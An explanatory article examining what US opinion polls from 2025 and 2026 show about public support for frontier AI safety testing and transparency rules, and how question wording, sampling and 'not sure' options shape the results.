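# What polls show about public support for frontier AI development alongside safety testing and transparency rules

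## What the polls ask about, and how a question can shape its answer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. For several years, pollsters have asked the public whether governments should impose safety rules on companies that do this work, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, found that more people usually support regulation than oppose it, across many kinds of rule.

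What people mean by their support is less clear. Some may think a country can test AI carefully and still develop it fast, because safety rules wouldn't slow development much. Others may expect the rules to slow development and want them anyway. A figure of 70% in favour does not show how many supporters hold each view.

### The rules, and where they stand

Pollsters ask about four main kinds of rule:

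- A transparency rule makes a developer publish or report its safety plans, test results or serious incidents.
- A safety testing rule requires a check of each model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. The tester may be the developer, an independent expert or a government body.
- An approval rule bars release until the government has agreed to it, much as a drug regulator must agree to a new medicine.
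- A pause stops work on more powerful models for a set time, or until some condition holds.

These policies differ a lot in how much they could slow development. A company can often publish a safety plan without delaying a release. An approval rule can hold a model back for months, and a pause is a delay by definition. So someone could consistently think that fast development is compatible with disclosure rules but not with approval rules.

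State laws in the United States are among the milder rules. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). It does not require developers to hire outside testers. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

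New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers must publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's public records law exempts the incident reports, so the public may not see them.

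*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares these laws with others up to June 2026 and lists four duties common to all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's risks and reduce those risks. Illinois also requires outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models, covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws.

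The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. On September 29 six companies signed a White House accord committing them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord's text leaves room for later legislation. For now, Americans who tell pollsters they want compulsory independent testing, or government approval before release, are asking for more than California, New York or the federal government requires.

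### Do rules slow development?

People who think that rules and development are compatible argue, at a minimum, that the rules place little burden on developers. Much of SB 53 turns into law what the major companies already say they do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues add that disclosure produces evidence about the risks. Governments need that evidence while they decide when to act, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed.

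The bolder claim is that rules help development. CSIS argues that a national framework built on the state laws could reduce the economic risks of misuse and raise trust in American technology abroad. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about how customers will behave. The Brookings piece also describes safety and innovation as "mutually reinforcing", but in discussing CalCompute, the law's plan for public computing resources, not its disclosure duties.

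The Trump administration is the most prominent advocate of the opposite view. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to CSIS, the administration argues that regulation burdens American developers, that a patchwork of state laws adds to the burden, and that the United States has to win a race against China.

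But the same Action Plan also proposes to build up the country's capacity to evaluate models, so the administration isn't against testing as such. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then publicly discussed an order requiring such models to be proven safe before release, but the order that followed was voluntary. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about whether testing should be mandatory, and a pollster who asks only whether companies should test their models for safety could get a yes from both sides.

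Polls can show which claim people believe, or what people would choose if rules did slow development, but they can't settle which claim is correct. Measuring what people believe and what they would choose requires different questions.

### Three ways to ask about one rule

A stand-alone question asks for support or opposition to one proposal and names no cost or rival proposal. A trade-off question names a cost, often with the words "even if". A forced choice makes the respondent pick between two or more stated positions. Suppose a pollster wants to ask about a rule that independent experts must test the most powerful AI models before release. Here are three invented wordings:

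| Form | Question | What the pro-rule answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Do you support or oppose requiring independent experts to test the most powerful AI models before release? | The respondent likes the idea when nothing stands against it | Whether they expect a cost, and how much they would accept |
| Trade-off | Do you support or oppose this requirement, even if new models then come out more slowly? | The respondent would accept some delay | Whether they believe the delay would happen, and how long a delay they had in mind |
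| Forced choice | Which is closer to your view: the government should require these tests, or companies should move as fast as possible to stay ahead of China? | The respondent ranks the tests above speed | Whether they think the country could have both |

A "no" answer to the trade-off version is ambiguous, because the respondent may dislike the rule, or may like it but object to the delay. The forced choice also has no option for people who think safety and speed are compatible. Someone who thinks that tests build trust and so speed things up still has to pick a side, and the pollster will count them as having put safety before speed.

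Another common fault in forced choices is the double-barrelled question or option, which combines two ideas so that nobody can tell which one the respondent was answering. Ipsos and Google asked people in many countries whether it mattered more to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to protect affected industries through regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the split as 58% to 41%. Each option joins a goal to a means. Someone who wants both new medicines and safety tests has no good answer, and "regulation" here means shielding industries, which has little to do with testing a model for dangerous abilities. The result is almost no evidence of what people think about frontier safety rules, although it could easily be quoted as such.

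A middle option can also affect how people interpret a poll. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risk than benefit, and 14% saw more benefit than risk. Reporting only the last two figures would suggest two pessimists for every optimist and leave out the largest group.

### Agreeing, guessing and not knowing

Agree/disagree questions invite acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement or proposal regardless of its content. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018 whether they agreed that AI, robots or both require "careful management", and 82% agreed while 6% disagreed. Some of that agreement surely reflects real concern. But the statement is also vague and hard to object to, and when other researchers asked Americans in 2021 about both careful management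 and government regulation, regulation had far less support.

Pollsters can check for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, by reversing the statement. In a 2022 survey across several countries that Dreksler and colleagues report, 71% of people disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed, and 17% agreed. Acquiescence would have lowered measured support for regulation here, so its effect, if anything, would be to make the 71% an understatement.

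Some respondents give an answer on the spot without any prior opinion on the matter, which is called a non-attitude. Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its polls, and in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about this person. Questions about rules for frontier models are likely to draw non-attitudes too, since few people can have thought about who should audit such a model. The GovAI review describes a theory in political science that people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever considerations are on their minds at that moment. If so, a pollster who mentions China or a delay changes what respondents average over, and people without a settled view may have no truer answer to give.

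A "don't know" option lets such people opt out, but only 11% of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used had one. The option can matter a good deal. Stanford HAI reports that in a 2025 survey across the 50 US states, 41% expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and about a third were not sure. Excluding the unsure respondents makes the split 60% to 40%, which turns the largest group into a clear majority.

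### Samples and margins of error

For a probability sample, a pollster picks people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. An opt-in panel consists of people who have volunteered to take surveys. Pollsters usually adjust opt-in results by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Familiarity with technology is an obvious concern in polls about AI. Zhang and Dafoe found that 58% of people with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, against 31% of those without, so a panel with too many programmers would overstate public support.

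Opt-in polls also attract some careless or dishonest respondents. The Pew Research Center found that 4 to 7% of their respondents gave bogus answers. These tended to be positive, which would add a few points of false support to almost any proposal.

A poll's margin of error measures only the chance error from surveying a random sample instead of everyone. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people gives an answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 people and an even split, that is 3.1 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. For a subgroup of 300, such as the Republicans in the sample, the margin grows to 5.7 points. The formula doesn't account for error caused by question wording, and for an opt-in panel it holds only if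 the volunteers behave like a random sample.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of wording is a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster randomly gives respondents different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in the answers must come from the wording. This works even in an opt-in panel, at least for the people in it. Zhang and Dafoe tested the careful-management statement this way. One group read about AI, another about robots and a third about both, and the answers did not differ significantly. But small effects are easy to miss, because when 1,000 people are split into two halves, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6 points.

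### Why it is hard to compare polls about AI

Without such an experiment, a reader who compares two polls is comparing wording, sample, date and sponsor all at once. Answers differed widely between two polls of US voters from July 2023, both by the polling firm YouGov with the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In one, 82% agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. In the other, respondents chose between government regulation and self-regulation after reading a reason for each, and 57% chose government, with 26% unsure. The questions are not equivalent, since a person can distrust both executives and the government, but a headline could use either number as the share of voters who reject self-regulation.

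Dreksler and colleagues found similar problems throughout the field. Their database holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Most of the questions ask about AI in general, which one respondent may take to mean a chatbot and another a weapon. Researchers have few standard measures, and as of January 2025 the reviewers knew of no survey that tracked American attitudes to AI over time. Of the studies whose sampling they could classify, 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. Only 17% of publications came with their raw data.

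They also warn that sponsors can choose which results to publish and can tilt a question without meaning to, and that findings can lose their context when others cite them. In July 2023, for instance, 65% of US voters supported requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release, but the pollster had first given them an argument for and an argument against. Surveys also seldom tell respondents about trade-offs, which is the biggest problem for anyone who wants to know whether the public sees a conflict between safety rules and development.

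## The Verasight poll of June 2026, which mentions no cost of rules

For Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 about three rules for AI companies. Academic researchers founded the firm, and it sponsored this poll itself. All three were stand-alone questions. Respondents said to what extent they supported or opposed:

- making companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems"
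- requiring a review of those systems by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment"
- letting the federal government block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk"

Respondents could choose strongly support, support, oppose or strongly oppose. They had no middle option and no way to say they weren't sure.

Verasight recruits its panel partly at random, from address lists and by text message, and partly through targeted online recruitment, so the sample falls between a probability sample and an opt-in panel. The firm weighted the results to match census figures, party support and the 2024 vote. Its margin of error is 2.8 points, compared with 2.4 under the simple formula for a sample of this size, because weighting makes a sample less precise.

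### Disclosure, outside review and blocking

Support was very high for all three rules. The totals below are from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and the party figures are from its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

| Rule | Support | Strongly support | Oppose | Democrats in support | Republicans in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety-test results | 89% | 55% | 11% | 90% | 88% |
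| Independent review before deployment | 89% | 53% | 11% | 91% | 87% |
| Federal power to block a risky system | 80% | 45% | 19% | 83% | 80% |

The first row is the clearest evidence on transparency rules, because the question names a specific duty and limits it to the most powerful systems. Many polls ask only whether people want AI companies to be more open, or want more regulation in general.

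It is a bit surprising that disclosure and independent review tied. Publishing test results is a light burden on a developer, while a compulsory outside review could delay a release. If respondents had been weighing how much each rule would slow companies down, disclosure should have had more support. They probably weren't thinking about speed, since nothing in the question prompted them to. Independent review also does well against a named alternative. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found, in a poll the same month, that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one.

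Support for blocking was 9 points lower, and strong support was 10 points lower. Some respondents may have objected to the heavier burden on companies, and others to giving the power to the federal government. Still, the proposal is much easier to support than a rule requiring permission for every new model, because the question is about a risk that has already been found, and its size is left unspecified.

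Support for disclosure hardly varied by party but varied more by age. Among people aged 65 and over, 63% strongly supported it. Among those under 30, 47% strongly supported it and 17% opposed it.

### How much respondents knew

Verasight ran the poll during a dispute between Anthropic and the government. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 13 that the company would disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government put export controls on them. Less than a week later, Verasight asked respondents whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe. More respondents picked the US government (30%) than Anthropic (14%), but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

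The 56% comes from a question about one company in a recent news story, and only 51% of respondents had heard of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. The figure therefore does not measure the share of Americans who know nothing about AI safety rules.

In another question, Verasight told respondents that AI companies had proposed regulations for their industry and asked about the companies' motives. Of those surveyed, 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15% thought both motives counted equally. The remaining 33% were unsure or said they didn't have enough information.

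According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that month making third-party testing mandatory and letting governments block high-risk deployments. So the public overwhelmingly backed rules much like his while distrusting the industry that proposed them. These views are compatible, since a rule can protect the public and also hurt a company's smaller rivals. But Verasight didn't describe any of the proposals to respondents, many of whom were probably judging the companies instead.

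### What a "not sure" option does

Unlike the trust and motive questions, the questions on the three rules didn't let people opt out. Another question gives a rough idea of how much an opt-out matters. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% said the government, 15% said the companies, and 35% weren't sure.

Blocking a release against a company's wishes is one way of having the final say, yet 80% supported blocking and only 49% wanted the government to have the final say. Most of the gap disappears when people who were unsure are left out, because 77% of the rest (49 out of 64) chose the government. The two questions differ in other ways, and this isn't a split-sample experiment, but it looks as though many of the people who supported blocking would have said "not sure" if they had been given that option.

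If a third of respondents on each side had also opted out of the disclosure question, support would have been about 60% and opposition about 7%. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by eight to one, so the direction of opinion seems reliable, though the near-unanimity may not be.

### Why people who know little can still agree

Familiarity with AI is now common but shallow. By June 2025, 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). They may not know what a safety test of a frontier model involves, and Dreksler and colleagues note that many surveys assume such familiarity without measuring it.

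Someone can support a disclosure rule without knowing any of this if they believe that AI could be dangerous and that companies shouldn't be the only ones to see the test results. Both beliefs seem widespread. In the Verasight poll, 90% were at least somewhat concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, 87% about biological or chemical weapons, and 85% about systems that humans can no longer control. 27% thought AI companies did more good than harm, while 37% thought the reverse. People use the same kind of reasoning about medicines and aircraft, which few of them could test either. An answer based on a general principle like this isn't a non-attitude, even if the person has never thought about the particular rule.

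Some of the support for disclosure and independent review may come from a habit of saying yes. Verasight also asked about a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, again with no cost mentioned and no "not sure" option. 69% supported it when the question attributed it to "a Senator", and 64% when it named Bernie Sanders, a difference about as large as chance alone could produce. Both numbers are high for such a drastic measure. Respondents may truly want it, but the result suggests that almost any proposal to make demands of AI companies would have won a majority in this poll. Disclosure and independent review came in 20 points above the stock transfer, and that lead is harder to explain by a habit of saying yes.

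### The Annenberg surveys

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability-based panel a more balanced question: whether government regulation of AI so far has been too little, too much or about right. Because the question offers both directions, people's tendency to agree can't inflate the result. Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adults said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much.

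The centre asked again between June 16 and July 19, a period that includes the two days of the Verasight poll. This time 68% of 1,320 adults said too little. The rise of 2.5 points before rounding is not statistically significant, because Annenberg's topline report gives a 95% range from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the average change was 3.4 points, and its 95% range also includes zero. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. So the panel could detect a real shift in opinion, and the spring's news about frontier models doesn't seem to have caused one on regulation.

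The figure for independents also fell from 72% in the first press release to 61% in the second, because the centre regrouped its respondents by party between the reports. Under the new grouping, independents stood at 61% both times.

Interviewing the same people twice also helps to detect non-attitudes. If people made up their answers on the spot, the correlation between their first and second answers would be close to 0. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. These correlations are far from perfect, but they suggest that most people have at least a leaning. The centre didn't publish a correlation for the regulation question.

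People have weaker views on the details. Only 1% of the spring respondents were unsure whether the government had done enough, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Part of the difference may come from how visibly each question offered an unsure option.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Two polls from 2025 seem to differ on how Americans feel about AI. When Ipsos asked whether the benefits of AI products and services outweigh their drawbacks, respondents split almost evenly, 42% to 41%. When Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities*, 2025). A year later, those figures were 52% and 9%, with 37% equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

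In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven tries to explain the contrast. On October 30, 2025, its researchers asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question, but not Pew's, and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT, while others thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. Among those who considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were larger and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered effects on society, such as job losses or privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

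This is suggestive, but the study is small and only loosely reproduced the Ipsos result, with 20% disagreeing overall, half the Ipsos figure. Respondents also were not assigned to think about themselves or about society, so people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up society when the interviewer asked them to explain.

The same ambiguity affects research on transparency. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 adults to pick the five most important principles for guiding AI research and development from a list. Respondents favoured values such as safety, transparency and accountability. Picking five is a little more demanding than answering yes or no, because each pick uses up a place. But the survey first described AI with examples such as self-driving cars, apps that recognise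 faces in photos, and music recommendations. A respondent who wants transparency from a music app may want to know why it suggested a song, which is unrelated to publishing the results of a test for weapons knowledge. The survey shows that Americans value transparency in AI broadly, but it is weak evidence about transparency rules for frontier developers.

Verasight's phrase "most powerful AI systems" has the advantage of being narrower. But Verasight opened the poll with questions about ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots, and never told respondents what safety testing was for. Respondents were at least as worried about privacy and the authenticity of information as about anything else on Verasight's list, so many may have been thinking of tests for false answers or leaked personal data.

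### Do the supporters see rules and development as compatible?

The same people answered every Verasight question, so if *a*% hold one view and *b*% another, at least *a* + *b* − 100% must hold both. Among adults, 89% supported the disclosure rule and 61% were very or somewhat excited about AI's benefits for scientific research, so at least 50% held both views. Since 65% were at least somewhat concerned about the United States falling behind China in AI, at least 54% had this concern and supported the rule.

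Annenberg's first topline report supports the same conclusion. Among people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 47% of those who expected a somewhat positive impact. The very positive group had only 84 members, so its figure could easily be off by ten points. But it is fairly clear that demand for rules extends well beyond people who would like AI to go away.

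This still doesn't show that people think they can have both safety tests and a lead over China. People can want both without having a view on whether they are compatible, as voters often do with lower taxes and better public services.

The poll gives a rough upper limit on support for a disclosure rule that would delay development. People who oppose disclosure when the question gives them no reason to are unlikely to support it when the question mentions a delay, so support should be at most about 89%, and it could be much lower. Verasight didn't ask whether respondents expected any of the three rules to slow development.

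## The Gallup poll of 2025, in which rules slow development

The polling company Gallup did mention a delay. Between April 25 and May 5, 2025, it surveyed American adults in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report how people chose between two positions:

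- The government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities develop more slowly as a result (80%).
- The government should put the fastest possible development first, even if that means reducing those rules (9%).

The other 11% were unsure. Party made little difference, with 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents choosing the rules.

This question is both a trade-off and a forced choice. It is fairly even-handed because each option has a drawback, and the sponsor, which wants the United States to compete harder in AI, had no obvious reason to tilt the answers towards rules. Verasight's 89% for disclosure was a rough upper limit on support for such a rule if it delayed development. Gallup's 80% suggests that support needn't fall far below that. But the polls asked about different rules a year apart, and some of Gallup's wording probably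 raised support for rules.

### What Gallup's respondents were agreeing to keep

Gallup used the word "maintain", which implies that the rules already exist. In spring 2025 the United States had few rules for frontier models, since Newsom didn't sign SB 53 until that September. People are often reluctant to give up a protection they think they have, so a question about introducing new rules might have drawn less support.

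Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so a respondent who worries about hackers stealing medical records would pick the rules, whatever they think about testing a model for weapons knowledge. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that 90% of registered voters were concerned about how technology companies collect, store and use their data.

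Gallup also didn't specify how long the delay would be. "More slowly" could mean that a new model comes out a week later, or that a medical advance takes another ten years. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup didn't explore which rules people wanted to keep. The 80% is therefore evidence of support for safety rules in general, but it doesn't show support for pre-release approval or any particular bill.

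### Who should write the rules and run the tests

In the survey, 97% of people agreed that there should be rules for AI safety and security. They were less united on who should write them, with 54% saying the government should, 53% saying companies should work together on a shared set, and 16% saying each company should write its own. These figures add up to more than 100%, so people could pick more than one answer.

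If Gallup asked everyone both questions, the 97% support for rules means that at most 3% of adults rejected them altogether, so at least two-thirds of the 9% who preferred speed must have wanted some rules. Very few adults seem to want frontier development with no rules.

Gallup asked more specifically who should test and evaluate AI systems for safety before release. Independent experts were the most common choice, at 72%, followed by the government at 48% and the companies themselves at 37%. This fits with the strong support for independent review in the Verasight poll, and Gallup gave respondents alternatives to choose from.

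Gallup asked whether people would accept slower development for "rules", not for these tests. At least 52% of adults (80 + 72 − 100) chose both independent testing and rules even if they slow development, again assuming that everyone answered both questions. Some of them may have been willing to wait for data protection but not for a safety test.

### How many people want both rules and an American lead

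In the same survey, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. Most people therefore seem to have wanted both rules and a US lead, and the same arithmetic confirms this.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% of adults (80 + 79 − 100) both wanted a lead and chose the rules. The share can't be larger than the smaller of the two groups, which is 79%. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 63% (0.80 × 0.79). Rounding and sampling error could shift all of these figures by a few points.

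This shows that most people want both safety rules and American leadership, rather than splitting into one camp for each. As with the Verasight figures, it doesn't show that they think they can have both. Someone who thinks safety tests barely burden developers would give the same two answers as someone who expects the rules to make the country lose its lead, would regret that, and wants the rules anyway.

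The answers are consistent, because a country can develop AI more slowly than it might have and still stay ahead if its lead is big enough or its rivals slow down too. But few respondents can have been counting on a growing lead, since only 12% thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI development, while 22% thought it was falling behind, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% weren't sure.

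The word "important" also covers both strong and weak support. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In that survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. The first two groups total 77%, close to Gallup's 79%, but nearly half of them said only "somewhat". People who hold the goal that weakly could put rules first without feeling much conflict.

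The guaranteed overlap is also much smaller in another survey. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in March 2025, 62% of US voters preferred strict rules to faster innovation and 65% thought it worth trying to preserve the American lead over China. At least 27% must therefore have held both views. The real overlap was probably larger, but Gallup's 59% depends heavily on its two wordings, both of which were easy to agree with.

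### Would the delay bother the people who accepted it?

An "even if" clause tests the strength of support for a rule only among people who dislike what the clause describes. Many Americans may not mind slower AI development, given that many more of them told Pew they were concerned about AI's growing use than excited by it. People who already think AI is moving too fast would see "more slowly" as a reason to support the rules, and Gallup counted them together with people who would regret the delay.

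Another article on the survey, Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, reports that 61% expected AI to improve scientific research in the United States. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 41% of adults expected this benefit and still chose rules over speed. Since a delay could hold back the research they hoped for, their answers are the best evidence in the survey that a large part of the public would accept a real loss. However, Gallup didn't remind them of the research when it asked about the rules.

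Competition with a rival country might matter more to people than a delay. Gallup's respondents shifted on autonomous weapons when a question raised that possibility. At first, 39% supported the United States developing such weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations had developed the weapons first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. The trade-off question about rules didn't mention other countries, so the 80% figure doesn't show how people would respond if it had.

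### Four similar questions

Other pollsters have offered much the same choice. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that the polling firm Change Research put its version to 2,299 registered voters. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a question from the Axios Harris poll, which surveyed 2,123 adults in May 2025, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025).

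The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) comes from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Bullfinch Group ran the survey online in September 2025. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026.

The last column of the table leaves out people who were unsure or didn't pick a side.

| Poll | Rules or caution | Speed | Result | Share for rules or caution among those who chose |
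|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI risk rises | 62% to 20% | 76% |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even if that means reducing the rules | 80% to 9% | 90% |
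| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Companies should go slowly and get AI right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Companies should go quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if they make mistakes | 77% to 23% | 77% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | "more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress" | "faster AI progress, even if it means less government oversight" | 54% to 23% | 70% |
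| Fox News, May 2026 | "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" | Put innovation first, even if the public faces more risk | 80% to 19% | 81% |

In every poll, respondents chose rules or caution over the alternative by more than two to one, including in the poll with the most unsure respondents. The result held across five pollsters with different sponsors and methods, which makes it more reliable.

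The size of the majority still varies a lot. The slowdown in development can't be the reason, because it is nearly the same in all five questions. The descriptions of the speed option don't explain the variation either. Gallup got the most lopsided result without mentioning mistakes or public risks, which might be expected to produce the biggest majorities.

The majorities more likely differ because people had to favour different things in order to choose caution. Demand Progress's cautious option was *more* government oversight, and its majority was the smallest. Change Research's was "strict" rules, and its majority was the next smallest. Gallup's was only to keep existing rules. This is a guess, since the five polls also differ in sample and date, but it fits the lower support that Verasight found for letting the federal government block a model.

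The Axios Harris question is about how fast companies should work, not about rules, and a person who wants companies to be careful may also want the government to stay out of it. The question belongs in the table because it shows that people accept slower breakthroughs, but its 77% shouldn't be counted as evidence of support for regulation.

### What happened when Demand Progress added a cost

The Demand Progress survey included both a stand-alone question and a trade-off question. Asked whether companies should be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, 76% of adults said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. The same respondents split 54% to 23% on the trade-off question, with 23% unsure.

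The share favoring rules was 22 points lower when the question set rules against speed. The share choosing speed was 11 points higher than the "no" share on the other question, and the unsure share was also 11 points higher. Among registered voters, support for rules was likewise 22 points lower, at 57% compared with 79%.

Some of that gap must come from other differences between the two questions. Proof of safety sounds like a duty on companies, while "government oversight" brings in an institution that many people distrust. The comparison isn't a split-sample experiment, so the effect of the delay alone could be much smaller than 22 points. Still, it suggests that polls that don't mention a delay overstate how many people would choose rules if they slowed development, and that a fair number of the people who stop choosing rules become unsure instead of favoring speed.

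### The Fox News poll, and people who answered "both"

Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file, and live interviewers spoke to about three-quarters of the respondents, so its poll depends less on volunteers than most online polls do. But its phrase "protecting public interests" is even broader than Gallup's. It could cover jobs, children or electricity bills, which makes it hard to oppose.

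If someone answered "both", the script required interviewers to reply, "Well, if you had to pick …", and record the side the person then chose. This is common practice in forced-choice polling and keeps respondents from dodging a hard question, but some people may actually believe "both". Fox News didn't publish how many people first gave that answer, and fewer than half a percent were recorded as "don't know". The 80% therefore includes an unknown number of people who initially answered "both".

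Fox News had found the same 80% to 19% split in December 2025, when it asked people to choose between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead of China and other nations (Fox News, 2025). The match between two such different questions could be a coincidence. It could also mean that many people were responding to the general contrast between care and haste and paid little attention to the particular drawback of going slowly in each question.

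Opinion varied more by age than by party. In the Fox News (2026) breakdown, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans put the public interest first, compared with 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those aged 65 and over. The age pattern was similar but less regular in the Axios Harris poll, where 91% of baby boomers, 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z preferred the slow approach.

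Older people also care the most about American leadership. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, against 26% of those under 30. The oldest group is also the most willing to slow down, which would be surprising if people generally thought rules and leadership conflicted. The two findings come from different surveys, so they can't show what particular individuals think, but they are evidence against the idea that Americans divide into cautious people and competitive ones.

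Gallup and SCSP ran a new survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) gives no new figure for the trade-off between rules and speed, so it's unclear whether the 80% has changed. It reports that the share of adults who consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% to 68% in a year, while trust in the technology stayed low and optimism about its economic effects fell. These findings don't suggest a large shift towards favoring speed.

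### People who like AI want rules too

The 2025 Gallup survey suggests that support for rules isn't limited to people who dislike AI. It found that 31% of adults trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, including 30% of those who chose the rules and 56% of those who chose speed. If only people who dislike AI wanted rules, the large majorities would be weak evidence that support for rules is compatible with support for development, because those people wouldn't care whether development suffered.

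These figures also suggest that roughly three-quarters of the people who trusted AI chose the rules. Of the 80% of adults who chose rules, 30% trusted AI, which is 24% of all adults. Of the 9% who chose speed, 56% trusted AI, which is about 5% of all adults. The 24% make up about three-quarters of the 31% of adults who trusted AI. Few people who trusted AI chose speed, though they were more likely to do so than others.

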